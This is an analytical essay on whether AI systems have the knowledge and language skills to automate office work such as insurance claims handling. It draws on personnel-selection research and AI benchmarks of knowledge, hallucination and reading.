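The language scores are hard to interpret because the test contained so little difficult language. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2, and none required level 4 or 5. Most adults would meet the level 1 demand. The test can identify a system that misreads simple sentences, but it could hardly reveal one that loses track of the exclusions in a ninety-page policy. A language score of 5 therefore comes more from the statistical model than from any difficult reading the system did. The test measured knowledge somewhat better, since 7% of the questions required level 4.

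Comparisons between capabilities are also shaky, because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one capability is as demanding as level 4 in another. It is reasonable to say that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at planning than GPT-4o-mini, but the claim that all six models are better at knowledge than at planning relies on comparing two separate scales.

The systems are also a limited sample. Most are small or older models, none is among the strongest of late 2026, and none had search, external memory or other tools. Newer models presumably have at least as much knowledge, so the finding that models are strong in knowledge should hold up better than the finding that they are weak in planning.

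Finally, Prunty and colleagues combined the two halves of the study into a suitability score, an average of a system's capabilities weighted by the employees' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Researching, administration and data analysis came out as the best places to start using AI, because they combined high importance with a good fit. But the score uses a geometric mean, which still lets a strength make up for a weakness. Its weights also measure how important a capability is, whereas a threshold depends on how much of it the task demands. An AI could therefore score high while falling below the minimum in an essential capability. Prunty and colleagues say the scores compare systems and don't predict success. Predicting success would require rating the difficulty of real work tasks, as the two models did for the benchmark questions.

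### Tests that predict who will be good at a job

Hiring tests provide another source of evidence. Employers have been testing applicants for about a century and can check how well the people they hired did the job. A test's *validity* is the correlation between its scores and later job performance, which researchers usually measure by supervisors' ratings. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for prediction, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly.

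For two decades the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which covered 85 years of research. It put tests of general mental ability at 0.51 and tests of job knowledge at 0.48. The figure for ability came from more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Then Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many of the accepted figures were much too high:

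| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list an even lower figure for general ability, 0.23, from newer data.

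The dispute is about *range restriction*, which also matters for what these studies can tell us about machines. Suppose an insurer hires only applicants with high scores on a reasoning test. Its examiners then all have similar scores, so the scores can't explain much of the difference between good and bad examiners, even if reasoning matters a great deal to the work. To estimate what the correlation would be among all applicants, researchers use a standard formula:

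*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the group they tested, and *u* is the spread of scores in the group they want to know about divided by the spread in the group they tested. If *r* is 0.25 among the examiners and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much, the corrected correlation is 0.36.

The formula is undisputed, but the estimates of *u* usually came from studies that tested applicants before hiring, while about 80% of the studies being corrected tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used the test to hire these people, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. Correcting these studies as if hiring had removed most of the low scorers made the results too high. In the example, the right answer might be close to the original 0.25, and the correction would have wrongly added 0.11.

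The old comparison was uneven in another way. Schmidt and Hunter say in a note that their data didn't allow them to correct the job-knowledge figure for range restriction. Their 0.51 for ability therefore included an upward correction that their 0.48 for knowledge did not.

Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues lowered the figure for ability too far. They made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, which is also a judgement call, and critics complain that they didn't account for how complex the jobs were. Schmidt and Hunter's figure for ability ranged from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Even if all of these are too high, ability probably does matter more in complex jobs, so 0.31 may well be too low for cognitive work. The figure for job knowledge is less contentious, since both sides put it between 0.40 and 0.48.

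The two tests also overlap, because people who score well on one tend to score well on the other. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between them at 0.48. The validity of two tests together, *R*, then follows from the three correlations:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

With the 1998 figures, this gives 0.58, clearly better than either test alone. With the revised figures and the same overlap, it gives 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the job-knowledge test alone. The calculation is rough because the overlap may also need revising, but it suggests that an ability test adds little once an employer knows how much an applicant knows about the job.

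This doesn't show that knowledge matters more than reasoning. Job-knowledge tests only make sense for people who have already learned the job, so they can't be used to choose beginners. They also partly measure how well someone has learned in the past, which depends on ability.

### Ability that works through knowledge

John Hunter and his colleagues tried to separate these effects with path analysis. The researcher draws an arrow for each possible cause, here from ability to job knowledge, from job knowledge to performance, and from ability directly to performance, then uses the correlations to calculate how strong each arrow would have to be. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its arrows. If the arrows from ability to knowledge and from knowledge to performance are both 0.5, the indirect effect of ability is 0.25, and a direct effect of 0.05 would be 20%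 as large.

The real data gave about that ratio. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, ran this kind of analysis on four studies with 1,474 people. Summarizing this and related work, Schmidt and Hunter report that the direct effect of ability is about 20% as large as the indirect effect in ordinary jobs, and about 50% as large for supervisors. So about five-sixths of the benefit of ability in ordinary jobs comes from knowing the job better, compared with about two-thirds for supervisors.

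In jobs of medium complexity, performance rises steadily with experience for about five years and then levels off, apparently because people have by then learned most of what the job can teach them. Among workers with no more than five years in the job, experience correlates at 0.47 with performance on a work sample. Over a whole career, experience correlates only weakly with job performance, because performance differs little between year 12 and year 25.

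*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. Their job knowledge predicted performance better than their ability did, and it accounted for the link between ability and performance.

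A well-known weakness of path analysis is that the researcher chooses the direction of the arrows. Performance may also raise knowledge, since good examiners may get more interesting files and learn more from them. The truck experiment helps somewhat, because the students took the knowledge test before they did the work. But a written knowledge test may still be partly a second ability test.

If Hunter's model is roughly right, both sides of the argument about AI can use it. People who think AI needs knowledge can point out that even bright workers do well mainly because they know the job. Those who think it is enough for AI to learn fast on the job can reply that this is how bright workers got their knowledge. The model fits both accounts because it describes people who had already had time to learn.

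Everybody in Hunter's data could reason at least as well as people who hold down jobs. The 20% therefore reflects the effect of slightly better or worse reasoning within that group, and we can't use it to predict what would happen to a worker who couldn't follow an argument at all. For this reason, hardly anyone would accept what the model, taken literally, implies about AI. Thanks to pre-training, a language model can know a lot without being a quick learner in the way a new examiner has to be. If only the direct effect of ability then remained, weak reasoning would barely reduce a knowledgeable machine's performance.

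### Crystallised against fluid ability

General mental ability tests usually mix questions about words and facts with abstract puzzles, so their validity doesn't show which part predicts performance. A meta-analysis of over 400 studies, spanning a century, compared the two directly. Tests of words and facts (crystallised ability) predicted grades in school and university, results in job training, and performance at work better than abstract puzzles (fluid ability) did. The advantage at work held for all jobs combined and for jobs of medium complexity. Fluid tests also predicted grades, but less strongly.

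This conflicts with a common intuition that puzzles measure "real" intelligence and vocabulary tests measure only schooling. It also complicates the old consensus that general ability is the best single predictor of job performance and that narrower abilities add little. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) reviews studies in which specific abilities predict performance as well as general ability does, and sometimes better.

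The obvious explanation is that jobs use acquired knowledge more than they use puzzle-solving. Another explanation would make the result much less relevant to AI. If Cattell was right about where crystallised knowledge comes from, a large vocabulary at forty reflects decades of successful learning, and perhaps curiosity and persistence too. It would then predict good work partly because someone who has learned well before will probably learn a new job well.

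A language model's vocabulary is not this kind of record, and it is little guide to how quickly the model would learn a particular insurer's way of doing things. The success of crystallised tests with people therefore carries over to models only to the extent that the tests work because the job uses the knowledge, rather than because they reveal good learners. Comparing the two kinds of test can't separate these explanations, though Hunter's path model offers some support for the view that the job uses the knowledge, since job knowledge itself seems to contribute much to performance.

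### Why a correlation among workers can mislead about machines

Everyone in a study of claims examiners can read, as can nearly everyone who applied for the job, so the correlation between reading ability and performance understates how much the work depends on reading. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 in a group ranging from people who can barely read to expert readers. By the range restriction formula, it drops to 0.28 in a group whose reading ability varies half as much, and to 0.06 in one where it varies a tenth as much, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most studies. Reading helps with the claims just as much in all three groups, and the correlation shrinks only because the poor readers are missing.

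Schmidt and Hunter, for example, report that years of education correlate at only 0.10 with later performance among applicants for the same job. They explain that applicants for a typical semi-skilled job might all have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, so the figure compares people whose schooling differs only slightly. Education still strongly affects which jobs people can get, and the low correlation does not mean that a worker could manage without any schooling.

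The abilities a job needs most may therefore never show up in these studies. Object permanence would have a validity of about zero among claims examiners, because they all have it. Job knowledge shows up clearly partly because workers differ in it. Some have been handling roof claims for ten years and others started in March. If we used validity to rank the abilities AI needs, reading would be near the bottom, below abilities that matter less.

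These studies also compare workers with one another, while full automation depends on whether an AI can do the job well enough. Schmidt and Hunter report that a professional or manager who outperforms 84% of colleagues produces 48% more than the average one, but an insurer that employs average examiners would be content with an AI that matched them.

Machines may also do the same work in a different way. Prunty and colleagues argue that human programmers depend heavily on planning and procedural memory, whereas AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. This may understate what recent models do when they write a large program, but the general point is sound. An employee who says that checking invoices takes working memory is describing how a person does the task, which a short program might do by comparing two columns. Prunty and colleagues think the only real remedy is to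 check predictions based on what jobs demand of people against what happens when organisations put AI to work.

The argument that a machine needs language is less vulnerable to these problems because it rests on the form of the work's inputs and outputs rather than on correlations. Even if the files were converted into another form, something would have to read them first.

The human evidence on knowledge is more detailed but harder to apply to AI. Knowing the job probably helps people partly because they read slowly and can keep little in mind, and a system that can read the whole manual in seconds doesn't share those limits. The rest of the advantage comes from knowing what to look for, which reading faster doesn't obviously help with.

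## How much AI models know, and how reliably

When people say that a claims examiner "knows a lot", they may mean any of four things. Breadth is knowing something about many subjects, from roofs to whiplash. Depth is knowing a great deal about one subject. Accuracy is how often the examiner's answers are right. The fourth is knowing what you don't know, which leads an examiner who has never seen a mould exclusion to look it up instead of inventing an answer.

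A model can be excellent at one of these and terrible at another. OpenAI's GPT-5 was both on a single test.

### General knowledge and the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, out of ten on each ability in their definition of AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
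| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

General knowledge has five parts worth two points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. For common sense, a model must score above 85% on questions about everyday physics and above 80% on questions about ordinary moral judgements. For science, social science and history, it takes the AP exams that American high-school students sit for college credit. Each subject with a top grade earns one point, up to two per part. That grade often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of test-takers, so the bar is respectable. But a model with no knowledge of chemistry could still get full marks for science with top grades in physics and biology.

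GPT-5's only missing point was in culture, where the tests include recognising a person from a photograph and a song from its opening bars, skills an insurer could do without.

Avoiding hallucination accounts for four of the ten points for retrieving long-term memories. One sample question is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the four points, a model must keep its hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. GPT-5 got zero. It had nearly all the general knowledge that the test covers, but it didn't reliably indicate when it lacked an answer.

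The four points are all or nothing, so a model that hallucinated 6% of the time would get the same zero as one that did so 60% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore have improved a lot on GPT-4 without gaining a point. A model could also get all four points by refusing to answer every question.

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, and only one of those points came from general knowledge. If this test is any guide, models already had most of their breadth of knowledge by 2023, which favours the view that they met this part of the requirement some time ago. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now well behind the best models.

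Hendrycks and colleagues' total AGI score doesn't directly predict automation, for which they use a separate term, "Replacement AI". This is an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They list it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. It could plausibly come first, since a system loses a point on the AGI test if it can't keep a musical beat, a skill most industries don't need. The total can also hide a fatal gap, because strengths in some areas offset weaknesses in others. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% but can't store any new memories.

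### Harder exams

Once models did well on tests for students, researchers wrote tests for experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The best score in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

The increase is huge, but part of it comes from how the exam's questions were chosen. Its organisers told reviewers to discard any exact-answer question that a model had got right. Anyone would score badly on a test made up of questions they had just got wrong, so the 8% score is a poor measure of how much models knew at the time. A new model that knew no more than the old ones would also have scored higher if it happened to miss different questions. This can't explain a rise to 74.2%, though. It matters more that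 the later score was achieved with tools, because a model that can search or run code isn't relying only on its parametric knowledge.

The exam also mixes knowledge with reasoning. Its makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it in October 2026. That could mean it got all 500 reasoning questions and 180 knowledge questions right, or the reverse, so its score on the knowledge questions could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in the middle, but a test meant to measure knowledge has to separate it from reasoning.

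### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis that does this better. The test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications, and they are meant to cover facts that only an expert in the field would know. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model being tested has no tools and must reply with the answer alone. It is told to say when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

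Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *N* is the number of questions, *c* the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones, there are three scores:

- Accuracy = *c* / *N*
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*N* − *c*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

Abstaining therefore costs nothing in the net score, while a wrong answer cancels out a right one. In November 2025 this changed the ranking a good deal. The first two columns below come from Jackson and colleagues, except that Claude 4.1 Opus's rate, like the last two columns, follows from the formulas and their other figures:

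| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku, a small, cheap model, but had a lower net score because it guessed so often. A model that answered no questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

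Jackson and colleagues also found that, among models whose size is public, bigger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently hallucinate less. This suggests that enlarging a model mainly increases how much it knows, and that how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge depends on other things.

Accuracy has since climbed quickly. The best score in the original paper was 39%. GPT-5.5 later led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 57%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 67%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The 79% comes from a harder version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy, so the real gain is larger than the difference in scores.

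The change in guessing has been less steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was back up to 59%, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

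| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | below 79% | 59% | over 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | below 79% | 50% | over 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | below 79% | 11% | 2% to 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below 79% | 4% | 1% to 4% |

Astra's accuracy was second to Fable 5.2's, so the other three models in the table also got fewer than 79% right. This limits the possible values in the last column, because the share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 67.

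### What the hallucination rate does not mean

Astra's rate of 59% means that it gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. The two are commonly confused. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The model actually got about 40% of the questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it didn't get right.

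The rate alone also doesn't show which of two models makes more mistakes. Haiku's rate is 26% and Fable 5.2's is 57%, but Haiku gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, compared with Fable's 12% on the harder version of the test, because Haiku had far more chances to guess. The two rates also cover different questions, since each counts only those the model missed. The questions Fable missed are presumably about the hardest or most misleading facts in the set.

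A model that knows very little can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, at one point had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a rate of about 4% at medium effort, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, Carbon gave wrong answers to no more than about 2% of all questions. Its rate almost triples at high effort, so a model's tendency to guess isn't fixed.

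How much guessing matters depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. Suppose instead that a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as a right one is good. A model with a probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above *k* / (1 + *k*). This cut-off is 50% when *k* is 1 and 90% when *k* is 9.

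Changing *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, can reverse the ranking. Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and 12% wrong. A hypothetical, more cautious model that got 60% right and 2% wrong would lose 58 to 67 when *k* is 1, but win whenever *k* is above 1.9. Telling a family that their policy doesn't cover a fire, when it does, surely harms an insurer more than twice as much as a correct answer helps it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, so that a model that always abstains wouldn't rank so high. Raising the penalty would make more sense for judging whether a model can work unsupervised.

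### Getting easy things right every time

A model may also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen.

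The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the sixteen-answer test. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the sixteen-answer test.

If Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% accuracy per answer would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors fall mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. An office could find these questions by testing the model beforehand, but not by comparing repeated runs. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

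People made mistakes on these questions too. With pen and paper, and typically about a minute per question, individual raters got 90.8% of the originals right. That figure is inflated because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four raters solved, but they had also written the questions to trip up models. Nobody asked the raters for sixteen answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would have gotten all sixteen right only 21% of the time, though people's mistakes probably cluster too. So 86% is a poor result for a machine that is supposed to work alone, but it isn't clear that a person would do better.

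Most of the wrong answers had little to do with knowledge, since 73% came from misreading images. In groups of questions without images, the nine best models got a perfect sixteen between 83% and 97% of the time. Knowledge did play a part in the 8% of wrong answers where the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a famous puzzle with a crucial detail changed. In these cases, knowing the standard version seems to have done harm. A model could make the same mistake with an insurance policy that departs from the usual wording in one clause. Human raters accepted false premises too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

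Kelly and colleagues also found that when models were wrong, Anthropic's expressed doubt in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. On AA-Omniscience, however, Google's newest models were much less likely to guess than Anthropic's. Recognising that you never learned an obscure fact may therefore be a different skill from noticing that you have miscounted the mugs in a photograph. But the researchers didn't check how often models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's models might hedge more whether or not they are right.

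### Law, medicine and business

The questions in AA-Omniscience cover six fields that account for 44% of US wages. In November 2025 no model led in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in that last field. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a hospital or an insurer still has good reason to check the results for its own field before the overall ranking.

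These scores are harder to relate to what a professional needs to know. One sample question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Hardly any practising lawyer could answer that from memory, or would need to. Jackson and colleagues give no scores for human experts. Fable 5.2's score of 79% therefore doesn't mean that it knows 79% of what a lawyer must know, and it may well know everyday contract law far more reliably than that. The test also draws only on published sources, which excludes material such as an insurer's internal guidelines.

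Surge AI's GDP.pdf is closer to office work. It gives models 100 professional documents from ten fields, totaling 4,592 pages, and a model passes a task only if its response meets every criterion set by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 33.2% in September. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the best score was still about 33% in November.

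This may be less bad than it sounds. There are 1,275 criteria, roughly 13 per document. If each document has one task and the criteria are independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass a third of the tasks. The documents also supply most of the facts, so a failure might come from misreading a table or footnote rather than a lack of knowledge. Still, a reply that gets 12 points right but overlooks one exclusion can lead to the wrong decision on a claim.

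There is also some evidence from real legal work. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations. The count doesn't measure how often models invent cases, because it also rises when more lawyers use models and when more judges check. Many of the filings probably came from weaker models than today's. Still, no lawyer remembers every precedent, and a competent one who can't think of a suitable case looks for one instead of inventing it, as these models did.

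Some testers now reject work that contains serious fabrications. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the law-software company Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that gives no credit to legal work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This is an example of the weakest-link rule described earlier, because extensive legal knowledge can't make up for the hallucination.

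Whether models know enough for professional work therefore depends on what kind of knowledge the job requires. Models passed well-educated adults in breadth of knowledge some time ago. The best models also have depth, and almost certainly know more expert facts across 42 topics than any one person, since few lawyers, for example, know much about coal coke. Whether they know more law than a good lawyer is unknown, because the tests lack human scores for comparison.

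AI models don't yet reliably recognize when to stop and pass a problem on. Out of every hundred questions that Astra can't answer correctly, it answers 59 anyway, while Gemini 4 Argon answers four. Argon's result shows that a strong model can mostly hold back, at least when instructed to. But the 96 questions Argon leaves unanswered still need answers, and if a human colleague has to provide them, the job isn't fully automated.

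## How well AI models read and write

A claims examiner uses several language skills on every file. The examiner decodes the words on the page, understands a paragraph of policy wording, and combines facts scattered through a long set of documents. The examiner also follows the company's written guidelines and writes letters in correct English telling each claimant what the company has decided and what happens next.

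In 2023, GPT-4 could write a competent essay but could not count the letters in "raspberry", so a model that does well at one language skill may still do badly at another.

### What full marks in reading and writing mean

GPT-5 got ten out of ten for reading and writing on the AGI test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed, and GPT-4 got six. The ten points break down like this:

| Part | Points | What a model has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
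|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and words | 1 | Count letters and syllables, fill in a missing letter | 0 | 1 |
| Reading | 3 | Understand a sentence, a paragraph and a document | 2 | 3 |
| Writing | 3 | Score at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE | 3 | 3 |
| English usage | 3 | Judge whether sentences are grammatical, find typos in a paragraph and in a longer document | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4 struggled with letters because models take in text as tokens rather than individual letters. It also could take in only a small amount of text at once (its context window), and it lost track of details when proofreading. GPT-5 fixed these problems and scored four points higher. GPT-4 already had the maximum score for writing, so the test can't show whether models' writing has improved since 2023.

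The reading questions start out very easy. One asks what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that is too large for a suitcase. The sample question for documents asks how long the battery warranty lasts, according to a product manual. To earn the point for documents, though, a model has to pass two harder tests. It must get more than 55% on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and it must have a hallucination rate below 1% on a test from the company Vectara, which checks whether a model's summaries add things that the original didn't contain. (This is a different measure from the AA-Omniscience rate.)

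The questions are hard even for human experts, who got about 54% with fifteen minutes per question, so a model that reaches the 55% pass mark reads long documents roughly as well as an expert in a hurry. Each question has four options, so a model could pass by knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest. An insurer would want a more reliable reader for a disputed $400,000 fire claim, and would give a human examiner more than fifteen minutes.

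The 1% limit is also less strict than it looks. If a model summarises each document in a thirty-document file separately, and 1% of its summaries contain an invented claim, about a quarter of such files will have at least one summary with an invented claim, assuming the errors are independent.

The writing test has the lowest bar for professional purposes. The GRE is an exam for applicants to American graduate schools, and a score of 4 earns the same three points as a 6. One sample task is an essay for or against making remote work the default for office jobs. The writer can choose which facts to use, and nobody loses money if one of them is wrong. A refusal letter, by contrast, has to give the right reason, cite the right clause and state the right appeal deadline.

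GPT-5's full marks show that it reads and writes at least as well as Hendrycks and colleagues expect of a well-educated adult, but not that it meets a professional standard.

### Experts' ratings on an adult literacy test

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked computer scientists whether AI could pass the literacy part of PIAAC, its test for adults aged 16 to 65. The test uses the kind of text people meet at work and at home, such as job adverts, emails, web pages, charts and lists. An easy question asks for one fact from a short text, often using the same words as the text. Harder questions involve longer texts, or several at once, with information that looks like the answer but isn't. The hardest also require some background knowledge, so even a reading test doesn't fully separate language from knowledge.

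Experts judged whether computers could answer the questions, and nobody tested a program on them. Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) reported the first round, in which eleven computer scientists met for two days in 2016 and answered yes, maybe or no for each question. The OECD's follow-up, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), used ratings made in 2021 by eleven experts, six of whom had taken part in the first round. They rated 57 literacy questions online, saw how the others had voted, discussed the disagreements for four hours, and could then change their answers. The OECD told them to imagine a research team with a million dollars and a year to adapt existing techniques to the test.

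By majority vote, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. Since the two groups were different, part of that rise could come from having more optimists in the second one. The six people who took part both times give a cleaner comparison, and their ratings rose even more:

| Difficulty of the questions | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 63% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 33% | 76% |
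| Level 4 and above | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 48% | 85% |

In 2021, AI did slightly better on the hardest questions than on Level 3 questions, probably because there were so few of the hardest ones. Both figures in that row would fit nine questions, with AI passing two in 2016 and seven in 2021.

The OECD's conclusion that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy slightly overstates the result. The experts rated AI as close to an adult at Level 3, and 90% of adults are at Level 3 *or below*. AI would therefore have outperformed adults at the lower levels and roughly matched those at Level 3.

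### How far to trust the ratings

The experts agreed fairly well about literacy. On the average question in 2021, 78% of those who gave a definite answer were on the same side. That is less agreement than it seems, because eleven people answering by coin toss would produce an average majority of 62%. The 78% also excludes people who answered "maybe" or "don't know", and about 40% of the questions had at least three such answers.

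The maths part of PIAAC shows how badly this method can go wrong. The average majority in 2021 was 62%, no better than coin tosses would produce, because one camp said AI could answer nearly every question and another said it could answer almost none. Some experts had imagined a separate program for each type of question, and others a single system that could do them all. Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher, rated AI at 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021, explaining that he was now assuming a more general system. The group's overall rating for maths fell by 14 percentage points over those five years, although AI had, if anything, improved.

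This problem probably affects the literacy ratings less. Rus lowered his literacy rating too, for the same reason, but the other five returning experts all raised theirs. The rise also fits the appearance of the first large pre-trained language models in 2018. I trust the direction of the change much more than the exact figure of 80%.

In the same 2021 exercise, most of the experts predicted that AI would answer every literacy question by 2026. Three experts from the first round had been more cautious in 2016, forecasting 91% at Level 3 and 80% on the hardest questions. The 2021 prediction was very probably right for questions that consist of plain text. *Putting AI to the test* reported in 2023 that both versions of GPT it tried beat the average student in reading on PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and models have improved greatly since. The prediction is less certain for charts,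 maps and simulated web pages, because misread images caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in late 2026.

The forecast has also come true for general-purpose models, which the experts weren't asked to consider. They pictured a team spending a year and a million dollars to build a system for one test, but an office can now give a general-purpose model an unfamiliar form without preparing the model first.

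### Why the OECD gave language three out of five

In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas. A core group of 30 experts built the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. Level 1 means problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means everything people can do in an area. AI only just reached level 3 in language, as the OECD's experts placed models such as GPT-4o on the border between levels 2 and 3.

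This seems to conflict with GPT-5's score of ten out of ten. GPT-5 is a newer model, which partly explains the difference. The OECD's ratings describe AI as of November 2024, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* left reasoning models such as o3 for the next edition.

The two scales also count different things as language. The OECD's experts didn't rate language models higher because they reason poorly, make things up, and can't learn as they go. Hendrycks and colleagues count all three weaknesses too, but separately from reading and writing. GPT-5 got zero for avoiding hallucinations and zero for storing new memories, and neither affected its score for reading and writing. The two assessments therefore agree on much of what models can and can't do, but differ on which weaknesses count as language weaknesses.

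The narrower definition of language is more useful for asking whether AI must master it first. If "language" includes critical thinking and continual learning, saying that AI needs language to do a job is nearly the same as saying that it needs to be intelligent. The OECD is aware that its scales overlap, noting that hallucination appears on several of them at different levels and that a later version may have to make them consistent.

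The rating of 3 also depends on how the experts built the scale. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so every area was rated 2 or 3. A 3 on this scale is unrelated to Level 3 in PIAAC. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. It has since measured how close AI comes to meeting the demands of each occupation, and found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, where people spend much of the day reading and writing.

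### Long documents

Finding the battery warranty in a manual takes one passage, but deciding an insurance claim often takes several. For example, page 12 of a policy might exclude water damage, page 31 might define "water damage" so that it doesn't include burst pipes, and an amendment on page 80 might restore cover for a flooded basement. An examiner who reads one of these pages perfectly but misses the others can get the decision wrong.

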